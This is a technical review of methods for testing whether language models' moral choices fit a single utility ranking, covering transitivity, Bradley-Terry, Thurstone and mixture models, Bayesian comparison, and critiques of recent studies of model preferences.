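A researcher can test for a specific hidden drawback by ruling it out in the text. For lost trust, the researcher can add to half of the dilemmas that nobody will ever learn what happened. If direct harm matters only because it damages trust, its weight should fall to zero in these secret cases, and in the 400-choice example the language model should save the larger group 90% of the time with or without direct harm. If the rate with direct harm stays at 60%, lost trust isn't the explanation. For the risk of failure,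 the researcher can state that the push will certainly stop the trolley, and use a separate question to check whether the language model treats this as true.

The reverse approach is to include the hidden loss of welfare without the direct harm. Suppose the researcher states that pulling a switch will damage public trust, and this affects the language model's verdicts as much as losing half a life. A similar loss of trust could then explain only about 15% of the 3.3 lives that direct harm cancels out. A researcher could also ask the language model to predict all the consequences of each option and use its predictions as the measure of welfare. This is less reliable, because the predictions may depend on the verdict, as Schein and Gray think happens in people.

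Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, come closest to such a design. They wrote 90 dilemmas that state the consequences of each action and of doing nothing, and gave them to ten fairly small language models. When the prompt did not rank moral priorities, nine of the ten put avoiding direct personal harm ahead of reducing overall harm. A model that weighs only the stated consequences should not give separate priority to avoiding direct harm.

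Two features of the study weaken this conclusion. The dilemmas state who dies but, in the footbridge case at least, don't mention trust or legal consequences, so unstated consequences like these could still explain the models' choices. Singh and colleagues also counted every refusal or unreadable answer as a choice of the default outcome, which in the footbridge case is to let the five die. If language models are more likely to refuse when a dilemma involves pushing someone to their death, refusals could account for some of the apparent priority on avoiding direct harm. The study reports refusal rates, which help show how large this effect could be.

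## Whether a model's moral choices fit a single ranking

The choice models in the previous section give every option a utility, so they assume that a language model's choices fit a single ranking. Researchers can test this without knowing the options' attributes by checking whether the choices are transitive, because no utility function can represent a cycle.

A cycle is therefore unusually strong evidence against a welfare-only model. Hidden consequences such as lost trust could explain why a language model won't push the stranger, but they can't explain a cycle. A language model that always picks the option with the most total welfare, hidden or not, ranks the options by welfare. (This assumes that an option's consequences don't depend on what it is up against.)

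Transitive choices are much weaker evidence in favour of such a model, because one ranking can combine any number of attributes, as the example with five values showed. The ranking also need not have anything to do with morality, since a language model that always picked the longer description would make transitive choices too.

### Transitivity when answers vary

Because language models can answer the same question differently, the definitions use probabilities. Let P(x, y) be the probability of choosing x over y. Suppose that P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least 0.5. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires

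P(x, z) ≥ 0.5

and strong stochastic transitivity requires

P(x, z) ≥ the larger of P(x, y) and P(y, z).

If weak stochastic transitivity holds for every set of three options, a researcher can rank all the options so that the language model chooses the higher-ranked option in any pair at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires that preferences not get weaker when the options are further apart in the ranking.

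The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both. It gives each option one utility, u, and sets

P(x, y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))))

This is the conditional logit model with a free utility for each option in place of weighted attributes. It implies that log odds add up, so if x beats y 73% of the time (log odds of 1) and y beats z 73% of the time, x has to beat z 88% of the time (log odds of 2). This requirement is strict because seven options form 21 pairs, and the model has to reproduce all 21 probabilities with six independent differences in utility.

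The Thurstone model instead draws each option's utility from a normal distribution every time the language model chooses. With independent draws,

P(x, y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where μ is the average utility of an option and σ² is its variance. The option with the higher average always wins more than half the time, so the averages give a single ranking and weak transitivity holds. If all the variances are equal, strong transitivity holds too.

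Strong transitivity can fail when utilities have unequal variances, so a failure is not evidence against a single ranking. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 10, 0.1 and 0.1. Then x is chosen over y with probability 0.54, y over z with probability almost 1, and x over z with probability 0.58. Strong transitivity would require the last probability to be close to 1. It is much lower because the utility of x varies so much that choices between x and either alternative are close to random. The utility of x might vary this much if a dilemma leaves the consequences of x unclear.

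The general random utility model drops the assumption that utilities are normally distributed and allows any joint distribution without ties. Each draw puts the options in some order, so this is a mixture model, and P(x, y) is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y. Suppose a language model uses the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy equally often, perhaps because it sometimes ranks by welfare, sometimes by honesty and sometimes by loyalty. Then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each two thirds of the time. The language model's most frequent choices form a cycle, even though every ranking it uses is transitive.

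A mixture can't produce every pattern, though. Rankings that put y above x have a total probability of 1 − P(x, y), and rankings that put z above y have a total probability of 1 − P(y, z). All other rankings put x above y and y above z, and so put x above z. It follows that P(x, z) is at least P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1, or

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

Satisfying the triangle inequality is neither necessary nor sufficient for a language model's moral choices to fit a single ranking.

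| Source of the choices | P(x, y) | P(y, z) | P(x, z) | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, equal steps | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Thurstone, unequal variances | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.58 | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Three equally likely rankings | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| One ranking, uneven errors | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | Holds | Fails | Fails |

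The language model in the last row follows the ranking xyz at least 90% of the time, yet no mixture of rankings can reproduce its choices, because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.90 = 1.08, which exceeds the maximum of 1 that a mixture allows.

### Sixty sets of moral choices

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, applied these ideas to violations of seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. They arranged 42 of Clifford's vignettes in six blocks, from the most severe violations to the least, with one vignette per principle in each block. Five language models then compared all 21 pairs in each block, judging which violation was morally worse.

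The researchers presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each language model. They switched reasoning off and read the first-token probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", so the results contain no sampling noise. Claude models are missing because Anthropic doesn't release these probabilities.

Wasson and colleagues ran three tests on each set. The first was weak stochastic transitivity. The second required the language model to follow one ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair. The third checked whether any mixture of rankings could produce the 21 probabilities. With seven options, satisfying the triangle inequality is necessary but not sufficient for such a mixture to exist, so they listed all 5,040 possible rankings and had a computer search for weights on them that reproduced the probabilities.

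| Language model | Sets that fit one ranking | Sets that fit one ranking at 0.9 | Sets that fit a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

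Wasson and colleagues conclude that the choices have only partial and unstable structure. But the choices were transitive in 36 of 60 sets, far more than chance would produce. A model that decided each pair by coin toss would make transitive choices in only 0.24% of sets, so we would expect none in 60.

Most of the failing sets are also close to a perfect ranking. Each set contains 35 groups of three principles, and a single cycle is enough to fail. The published results list 39 cycles among the 2,100 groups, or 1.9%, whereas random choices would give 25%. Of the 24 failing sets, 15 have just one cycle, and reversing one of the 21 choices would leave a perfect ranking. GPT-5.2 fails only in the second block, where it can't consistently order three violations: interrupting a mayor's speech, telling a woman that she looks like her bulldog, and vowing, as a former general, never to buy American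 products.

The low number of sets that fit a mixture is harder to interpret. When answers are decisive, even small errors can violate the triangle inequality, as the last row of the earlier table shows. At least three of the eight sets that follow one ranking at the 0.9 level still fail the mixture test. A failure can therefore mean that the language model has one ranking but makes errors at uneven rates. This explanation is less convincing for Gemini and Llama, which rarely or never follow a ranking that decisively.

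### Reversing the order of the options

Reversing the order in which the two violations appeared changed the ranking, or the list of cycles, in 26 of 30 cases (five language models with six blocks each). It changed whether the choices fit any single ranking in eight cases, and whether they fit a mixture in five.

The figure of 26 combines very small changes with very large ones. In GPT-5.2's first block, the only change is that sanctity and authority swap places near the bottom. But Llama, Gemini and Grok together have five blocks with a ranking in both presentations, and in all five the second ranking nearly reverses the first, with 17 to 20 of the 21 pairs flipped. In one of Gemini's reversed rankings, a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for a rival team ranks as worse than a woman swerving to run over a squirrel.

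Grok seems to respond to the content of the vignettes in one presentation and to give the opposite answers in the other. A strong preference for the first or second position would also reverse its choices, but its rankings would then have to follow the order in which the researchers listed the vignettes. In the original presentation, Grok's rankings of the first and fourth blocks instead each differ from GPT-5.2's by a single swap of adjacent vignettes, and GPT-5.2's rankings of those blocks hardly depend on presentation order.

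That would be strange behaviour, but the same result would appear if the analysis had assigned some of the reversed answers to the wrong vignette. Wasson and colleagues have released the probabilities, so other researchers can check. Such an error would make the figure of 26 too high, but it wouldn't change the number of sets that pass each test, because reversing a ranking produces another ranking.

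### How averaging can create a ranking

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each language model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, four of the five models passed both the single-ranking test and the mixture test. All four ranked violations of physical care worst and violations of loyalty least bad, much as most people do. Even Gemini passed the mixture test, although none of its separate sets of probabilities had.

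For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matches none of the rankings in their separate sets. GPT-5.2's averaged ranking does appear in Wasson and colleagues' results, in both presentations of the fourth block, although they claim that it has no match either.

An example with three options shows how an average can be more orderly than its parts.

| | P(x, y) | P(y, z) | P(x, z) |
|---|---|---|---|
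| First set | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second set | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

The first set has a cycle in one direction and the second has a cycle in the other, and both violate the triangle inequality. Their average fits the ranking xyz and also fits a mixture. Averaging sets that fit a mixture always gives another set that fits a mixture, so averaging can create a fit to a mixture but never remove one, though it can do either to a fit to a single ranking.

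Contradictory answers make the mixture test especially easy to pass because they average out near 0.5, and any three probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3 satisfy the triangle inequality. If some of the reversed answers do belong to the wrong vignettes, that mismatch alone would bring those language models' averages close to 0.5.

Averaging over blocks also changes what is being ranked, because the language model ranks seven particular acts within each block, while the average is meant to rank principles. A language model could rank the acts in every block perfectly without having a ranking of principles. For example, it might rank killing stray cats as worse than blocking one's wife from leaving home, but forbidding her to choose her own clothes as worse than throwing rocks at cows. Human raters judged the physical-care violation more severe than the loyalty violation in every block, so the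 averaged ranking could reflect the severity of the examples instead of the importance of the principles.

### Coherent preferences over 500 outcomes

Other researchers have found much more consistent choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. They fitted a Thurstone model with a separate average and variance for each outcome, then checked how well it predicted held-out choices. Its accuracy rose with the size of the language model, and the probability of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% for the largest ones. They conclude that coherent value systems emerge as language models grow.

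The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions. Their cycle rates, just under 1% and 1.9%, are not very different, but Mazeika and colleagues report the rate itself, whereas Wasson and colleagues report how many sets have no cycles at all. If each group of three options had a 1% chance of a cycle, independently of the others, about 30% of sets with seven options would still contain at least one. A list of 500 outcomes contains 20.7 million groups of three, so even a rate well below 1% means many thousands of cycles. No language model in either study would be likely to pass a test that allows no cycles on a list of that length.

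Held-out accuracy can also be high when a model's choices don't fit a single ranking. If the choices among seven options contain one cycle, they fail the strict test, but the best ranking still matches 20 of the 21 pairwise choices, or 95%.

The choice of outcomes also affects how often cycles appear. Cycles are unlikely unless options are close in value, and three outcomes picked at random from the 500 will often be far apart. The list includes receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. Wasson and colleagues, by contrast, matched the violations in each block for severity, to within about one point on a five-point scale. A consistent ranking of the 500 outcomes shows that a language model can order very different outcomes, but it is little evidence of how consistently the model weighs loyalty against fairness when the two are nearly balanced.

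The studies also treat order effects differently. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options before fitting their model, because they think a language model that always answers "A" is expressing indifference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, whichever option came first. Averaging also markedly improved held-out accuracy.

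This is good evidence that GPT-4o has a preference behind its habit of answering "A", but not that the habit expresses indifference. A constant bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern, because it would determine the answer whenever the difference between the options was small. Suppose the bias adds 3 to the log odds of "A", and the language model prefers x to y by 1. It chooses x 98% of the time when x comes first and 12% of the time when x comes second. The average is 55%, which looks close to indifference, but without the bias the model would choose x 73% of the time. A researcher with access to token probabilities can recover the difference of 1 exactly by averaging the log odds of choosing x (4 and −2) instead of the probabilities.

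Averaging over the two orders of one question is therefore easier to defend than averaging over different vignettes. If the pull toward one answer position is constant, the option the language model prefers still has the higher average. But a model that always answered "A" and had no preferences would average 0.5 on every pair, and would pass the tests for a single ranking and for a mixture. So showing coherence also requires showing that the averaged choices are clearly different from 0.5.

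### Rankings that don't affect effort

A fitted ranking may describe a language model's answers to paired questions but have little influence elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) first repeated the procedure from *Utility Engineering* with seven newer language models and four kinds of outcome. Three involved saving lives, grouped by religion, animal species or nationality, and the fourth involved political policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and outcome type, the fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, with a minimum of 88.9%. Some of the choices about lives may have been easy because one option saved many more than the other, but accuracy was still 92.1% for policies, which involve no such numbers.

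The outcomes then served as prizes. Each language model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. That outcome came from either the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. A panel of other language models, which didn't know the prizes, compared the two entries.

Entries with the preferred prize won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. No combination of language model and task showed a reliable improvement. The writing could have been better, since entries written with an added instruction to make a strong effort beat ordinary ones 76.8% of the time. Prizes could also affect the results. When winning would fund something harmful, entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated prize.

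Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in paired choices aren't evidence that those preferences motivate a language model in other settings. This seems right. Someone can sincerely prefer one charity to another and still write an equally good essay for either. But when Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest language models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The rankings therefore help predict some other choices between outcomes, though not how hard a language model works to bring an outcome about.

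### A budget test for survey answers

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* tests whether a model's choices fit a single utility, using a method economists developed to study shoppers. If a shopper buys one basket when a cheaper one was available, economists infer that the shopper prefers the basket they bought. The choices fit a utility if no chain of these preferences contradicts itself, a condition called the generalised axiom of revealed preference.

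Seror (2025) used five moral statements, such as that it is acceptable to put a few people at some risk to save many lives. A language model chose one of 100 complete sets of ratings instead of rating each statement freely. The sets in a round were all at the same weighted distance from one corner of the scale, so a set that was further from that corner on one statement had to be closer to it on others. The corner and the weights changed over 160 rounds, with one unrestricted round at the start.

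None of the 39 language models was fully consistent, so Seror compared each one with 1,000 simulations that chose at random from the same sets. Seven were more consistent than at least 95% of their simulations. If all 39 had answered at random, about two would have reached this level, and the chance of seven or more would have been around 0.3%. Some of the seven therefore probably do better than chance, but the test can't identify which.

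Five other language models were less consistent than 95% of their simulations, which is also more models than expected. This suggests that the choices can be non-random in ways unrelated to a stable utility.

Consistency was low even among the seven models. The index Seror used, which is 1 if the choices never contradict one another, ranged from 0.33 to 0.42. At a value of 0.4, contradictions disappear only if one ignores every alternative that costs more than 40% as much as the chosen set. Seror points out that these values are probably too low, since a language model could choose only from 100 randomly drawn sets and its preferred answer was often missing.

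Seror also estimated each language model's ideal ratings. For the seven models that passed, these were between 2.2 and 3.1 on a scale from 0 to 5, which he interprets as mostly neutral moral views. But the design treats both ends of the scale nearly alike, so random choices would also average about 2.5. One of the seven, the very small Llama 3.2 1B, had rated every statement 0 in the unrestricted round, so its near-neutral estimates may reflect the design more than its views.

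This test requires a language model to compare 100 rows of five numbers and keep the same priorities over 160 separate prompts. A model could fail because it has difficulty with the format, even though it might be perfectly transitive when choosing between two vignettes. Passing only means doing better than random choice, which is a much lower standard than fitting a single ranking.

### Different rankings in different contexts

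Even when a ranking fits well, it may hold only for one kind of prompt. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities they estimated were stable when they translated the questions, changed the option labels or inserted unrelated computer code. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task instead. Five language models made the same paired choices with no context and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

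One experiment compared 15 countries on six traits, some subjective (such as having "better vibes") and some objective (such as life expectancy). For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether each pair of contexts led to different choices. Of the 300 tests, 37% were significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Llama 3.1 8B was the least sensitive to context, with 15 significant differences out of 60, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with 33. More capable models may therefore have more coherent preferences within one context and also change them more between contexts.

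Most of those questions aren't moral, but a second experiment used 50 outcomes in the style of *Utility Engineering*. Different kinds of outcome stayed in broadly the same order in every context, but outcomes of the same kind often changed order. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region are worth one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

Small changes in utility can have large effects on exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues, who estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, assumed that the utility of saving N lives is a × ln(N) + b. If only b changes between contexts, a change of 0.9a multiplies an exchange rate by about 2.5. When a language model responds only weakly to the number of lives, a is small, so a slight shift in its preferences can change the exchange rate greatly while leaving most of its choices the same.

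Trhlik and colleagues conclude that fitted preferences describe a language model in a particular context, not the model as a whole. If each context has its own ranking, choices pooled across contexts come from a mixture of rankings, and the average ranking may not apply in any context. A researcher who knows the contexts can fit a separate ranking to each. If the source of the variation is unknown, the researcher has to infer the number of rankings from the choices, for example by a Bayesian comparison of one Bradley-Terry ranking with a mixture of several.

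## Bayesian comparison of one ranking with several

A mixture of rankings can always fit a language model's choices at least as well as a single ranking, because a single ranking is a mixture whose rankings are all the same. A fair comparison therefore has to penalise the mixture for its extra flexibility, and held-out prediction is one way to do this. Bayesian methods can use the same choices for fitting and for comparison, but they need a prior for every parameter, and the result can depend on those priors.

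### Marginal likelihoods and Bayes factors

The marginal likelihood of a hypothesis M is its average likelihood over the prior:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

Here D is the data and θ the parameters. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two hypotheses' marginal likelihoods. Multiplying the researcher's initial odds on the hypotheses by the Bayes factor gives the odds after seeing the data.

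The language model approved of pushing the stranger in seven out of ten answers. If the chance of approval is exactly 0.5, the likelihood of these answers is 0.00098. A rival hypothesis allows any chance from 0 to 1, with a uniform prior, so its likelihood is averaged over that range. The likelihood reaches 0.0022 at 0.7 but is much lower at most other values, and the average is 0.00076. The Bayes factor is therefore 1.3 in favour of 0.5, even though the rival's best fit is 2.3 times as good. Averaging lowers the likelihood of a flexible hypothesis when many of the parameter values it allows fit badly.

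In the example with 400 choices, direct harm lowered the rate of saving the larger group from 90% to 60%. With uniform priors on the rates, the Bayes factor is about 8 billion in favour of the two-attribute model over the welfare-only one, and almost any reasonable prior would lead to the same conclusion.

When the evidence is weaker, the choice of prior can change which model the Bayes factor favours. Suppose there are only 20 choices in the same proportions, so that the language model saves the larger group in nine of ten cases without direct harm and six of ten with it. If the weight on direct harm has a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the Bayes factor is about 1.3 in favour of two attributes. With a standard deviation of 10, it is about 2 in favour of welfare alone, and with 100 it is about 20. A standard deviation of 100 is a strong assumption, even though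 it may look like an admission of ignorance. It puts 96% of the probability on weights beyond ±5, and a weight of that size would turn an even choice into one that goes the same way more than 99% of the time. The two-attribute model loses under this prior because it predicts a far larger effect of direct harm than the choices show.

### BIC, WAIC and leave-one-out

The integral is often hard to compute, so many researchers use the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC):

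BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

L is the highest likelihood the model can reach, k is the number of free parameters and n is the number of observations. A lower BIC is better, and half the difference between two BIC values approximates the logarithm of the Bayes factor. For the 400 choices, the extra weight raises 2 ln L by 50.6 and the penalty by ln 400, or 6.0, so BIC is 44.6 lower with two attributes. This gives a Bayes factor of about 5 billion, reasonably close to the 8 billion above. BIC still assumes a prior, roughly one that carries as much information as a single observation.

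Other criteria estimate how well a model would predict new data. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each observation from all the others and adds up the logarithms of the predicted probabilities:

Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | all other observations)

The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) estimates almost the same thing from a single fit:

WAIC = −2 Σᵢ [ln E p(yᵢ | θ) − Var ln p(yᵢ | θ)]

The expectation and variance are taken over the posterior, the distribution of θ given the data. The variance term penalizes flexibility, because a more flexible model leaves more uncertainty about each prediction. Researchers often multiply the leave-one-out score by −2 as well, so that lower is better for both criteria.

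The marginal likelihood also measures prediction. It equals the probability of the first choice, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, so it includes early predictions, which depend almost entirely on the prior. Leave-one-out cross-validation includes only predictions made from nearly all the data, so the prior usually matters much less.

The two approaches can disagree about small effects in large samples. Suppose a researcher collects 40,000 independent choices, and the language model saves the larger group 75.5% of the time when this causes no direct harm and 74.5% when it does. Adding a weight for direct harm improves the fit by 5.3. BIC's penalty for the extra weight is 10.6, so it favours welfare alone by a Bayes factor of about 14. Leave-one-out's penalty is equivalent to about 2, so it favours two attributes. Someone who wants the best predictions should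 keep the second attribute, even though the evidence that direct harm matters is weak. If direct harm had no effect, leave-one-out would still favour the larger model in about 16% of samples, whatever their size. With BIC, that share is about 1% for 400 choices and falls as the sample grows.

WAIC is more suitable than BIC for counting the rankings in a mixture. BIC's derivation assumes that the data determine every parameter, an assumption WAIC doesn't need. If a second ranking has a probability of zero, its utilities have no effect on the predictions, so the data can't determine them.

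### When 400 samples are really 20 dilemmas

Like the likelihood-ratio test, all of these calculations treat the 400 choices as independent. Suppose they are really 20 samples from each of 20 dilemmas, ten with direct harm and ten without. The effective number of observations is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of samples per dilemma and ρ is the correlation between samples of the same dilemma. With a correlation of 0.9, the 400 samples are worth about 22 independent choices. With a correlation of 1, they are worth 20.

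The table shows what happens to the evidence if the proportions stay the same but each dilemma counts once.

| Measure | 400 independent choices | 20 dilemmas, each counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio statistic | 50.6 | 2.5 |
| Difference in BIC | 44.6 for two attributes | 0.5 for welfare alone |
| Bayes factor estimated from BIC | 5 billion for two attributes | 1.3 for welfare alone |
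| Bayes factor with uniform priors | 8 billion for two attributes | 1.3 for two attributes |
| Difference in leave-one-out score | 24.3 for two attributes | 0.3 for two attributes |

The two Bayes factors in the last column favour different models, but both are so close to 1 that the data barely distinguish the models. The researcher needs more dilemmas, and more samples of the same 20 won't help.

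One remedy is to give each dilemma its own random effect:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₁W + β₂h + u

P is the probability of saving the larger group, W is the difference in lives and h indicates direct harm. The new term, u, has a separate value for each dilemma, drawn from a normal distribution whose variance the researcher estimates. It accounts for anything else about the dilemma that affects the answer, such as the wording or the victim's occupation. When samples of the same dilemma nearly always agree, this variance is large, so the uncertainty about the weight on direct harm depends mainly on the number of dilemmas.

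Random effects alone don't fix leave-one-out cross-validation. If the researcher removes one sample, the model can still estimate the dilemma's random effect from the other 19, so it will predict the missing answer even if its attributes are useless. The researcher can fix this by holding out all 20 samples together and predicting them without knowing the dilemma's random effect.

The same problem arises with the language models. A researcher who wants to generalise from ten models to others needs random effects for the models, and should hold out whole models. Holding out whole families is safer still, because a model's answers can be predicted from those of closely related models.

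### Several rankings inside one language model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, apply these ideas to the choice between one ranking and several. They gave seven open-weight language models four tasks, each with 50 items. The two factual tasks were to pick which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The two subjective tasks were to pick which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people to sacrifice when a car is out of control.

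The people in the last task came from the Moral Machine and differed in attributes such as age, profession and whether they were crossing legally. Every dilemma was a choice between one person and another, so a welfare-only model that counts lives would assign both options equal value.

Each language model compared all 1,225 pairs of items in each task. The researchers used four versions of the prompt and both orders of the options, sampled repeatedly at each model's default temperature, and labelled the options with random letters.

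They first tested strong stochastic transitivity. They ranked the items by Borda count, which is an item's average probability of being chosen over the others. For each set of three items, they compared the probability of choosing the top item over the bottom one with the probabilities of choosing the top over the middle and the middle over the bottom, and calculated how far the first fell short of the larger of the other two. They then simulated the shortfalls that sampling noise would produce if every choice probability depended only on the difference in Borda counts.

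The observed shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. They remained significantly larger when the researchers analysed each combination of prompt and order separately, so averaging over prompts or positions can't fully explain the difference. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

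Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model holds several rankings and draws one of them for each comparison. In their mixture model, the probability of choosing item i over item j is

P(i, j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)))]

Each component k is a Bradley-Terry model with its own utilities θ, and πₖ is the probability of drawing it. The term αₖ is the probability that the language model picks either option at random, with equal probability, instead of using the utilities. The mixture includes this term because language models often decline to choose in difficult cases, or say they are picking at random.

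They allowed up to five components and used a Dirichlet process prior, which discourages unnecessary ones. Under this prior, the first component takes a random share of the total probability, the next takes a random share of what is left, and so on. The concentration parameter controls the size of these shares. At 0.1, the first component gets 91% on average, and at 0.5 it gets 67%.

To summarise the result, they calculated an effective number of components:

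exp(−Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ)

This equals 2 for two equally likely components, but 1.4 if one has a probability of 90%. The estimates were as follows.

| Respondent | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
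| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

In the human data, the largest component has a probability of 59% and tends to prioritise vulnerable people. A second, with 26%, prioritises lawful people of high status, such as doctors and executives, over children and pregnant women. These components may just correspond to groups of people who disagree, but that can't explain multiple components in a single language model.

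Gemma 4 31B has one component, which ranks children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The component's utilities have a rank correlation of 0.68 with those of the largest human component. This single ranking varies with age, pregnancy, profession and criminality, even though the number of lives is always the same.

Finally, the researchers compared the models' predictions by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the item pairs into five groups, held out every comparison of the pairs in one group, and fitted the models to the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as both a standard Bradley-Terry model and one with coin tosses, with the largest gains for moral dilemmas and half-lives. Holding out whole pairs was right, because otherwise repeated samples of the same pair would have appeared in both the fitted and the held-out data.

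### Whether the components are sets of values

Chawla and colleagues interpret the components in moral dilemmas as coherent systems of value, and describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts". Their predictive results show that a single Bradley-Terry model is often inadequate, but the inference from this to several systems of value is much less secure.

The factual tasks give the clearest reason for doubt. A city has only one population, yet four of the seven language models have at least two effective components when they compare cities. The models average 2.8 effective components for moral dilemmas, 2.4 for half-lives, 2.3 for populations and 2.0 for jokes. If several components can arise without a difference in values, finding them in moral answers isn't enough to show that values differ. Chawla and colleagues attribute the factual components to confusion about particular items,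 but confusion about particular people could also produce components in the moral dilemmas.

DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about Denver show how this might work. Denver is the 19th largest US city. Two components, with a combined probability of 41%, rank it third among the 50 cities, while the largest component ranks it 41st. A Thurstone model with a single ranking could describe this more simply by giving Denver's utility an unusually large variance. Such a model can violate strong transitivity, as the earlier example with unequal variances showed.

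The transitivity test therefore excludes less than Chawla and colleagues claim. They conclude that no single utility, however noisy, can explain the choices, but their argument applies only when every option has the same kind of noise. The Thurstone model from *Utility Engineering*, which they include among the models they reject, gives each outcome its own variance. Comparing that model directly with the mixture on held-out pairs would be informative.

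The mixture also fails to explain at least some of the violations. In eight of the 28 combinations of language model and task, the effective number of components is 1.00. With one component, the formula always satisfies strong transitivity, but the choices violate it in all eight combinations, including Gemma 4 31B's moral choices. OLMo 3 7B has one component for half-lives and GPT-OSS 20B has 3.86 for moral dilemmas, yet OLMo's typical excess shortfall (0.077) is about three times GPT-OSS's (0.026).

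The predictive gains don't closely follow the number of components either. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small or absent gains for jokes and populations to fits that are nearly single-component, but their estimates of the number of components go up to 3.49 for jokes and 4.86 for populations.

The exact numbers may also be unreliable. The researchers tested the method on simulated data with one, two, three and five components. It recovered a single component almost perfectly, but was less accurate with five, especially for the less common components. Five is also the maximum the method allows, so DeepSeek-R1 14B's estimate of 4.89 for moral dilemmas might reflect five components or more. Recovery was also poor when coin tosses dominated, or when there were many components with similar utilities. Similar utilities seem likely in ethics, since people with different moral theories still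 agree about most cases. For four of the 28 fits, including Qwen 2.5 14B's moral choices, the algorithm that estimates the posterior did not converge properly.

The prior may also affect the counts. Chawla and colleagues give a formula for the number of components expected to be in use before seeing the data. For 9,800 comparisons (one for each pair in each of the eight conditions), it gives about one component at a concentration of 0.1 and about five at 0.5. They used both values in their simulations but kept the concentration fixed when they analysed real choices. Repeating that analysis with several values would show how much the counts depend on the concentration.

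The intervals around the estimates are probably too narrow. For DeepSeek-R1 14B's moral choices, the 95% interval is only 4.86 to 4.91. The mixture has no random effect for each pair, so it treats repeated samples of a pair as independent evidence about the rankings. If a particular combination of descriptions affects the answer in a way no ranking captures, more samples will make that effect look more certain, and the mixture may fit it with extra components. The component counts also come from answers pooled over all prompts and orders. If a role-playing prompt leads to a different ranking, that ranking could appear as a separate component, even though the language model uses only one ranking at a time.

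Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate several rankings from correlated noise, and that they have no independent evidence for the components. Suppose a language model's utilities for saving a doctor and an executive rise and fall together because both depend on how much weight the model happens to give status. One could describe this as a set of rankings or as one average ranking with correlated noise, and both descriptions could give the same choice probabilities.

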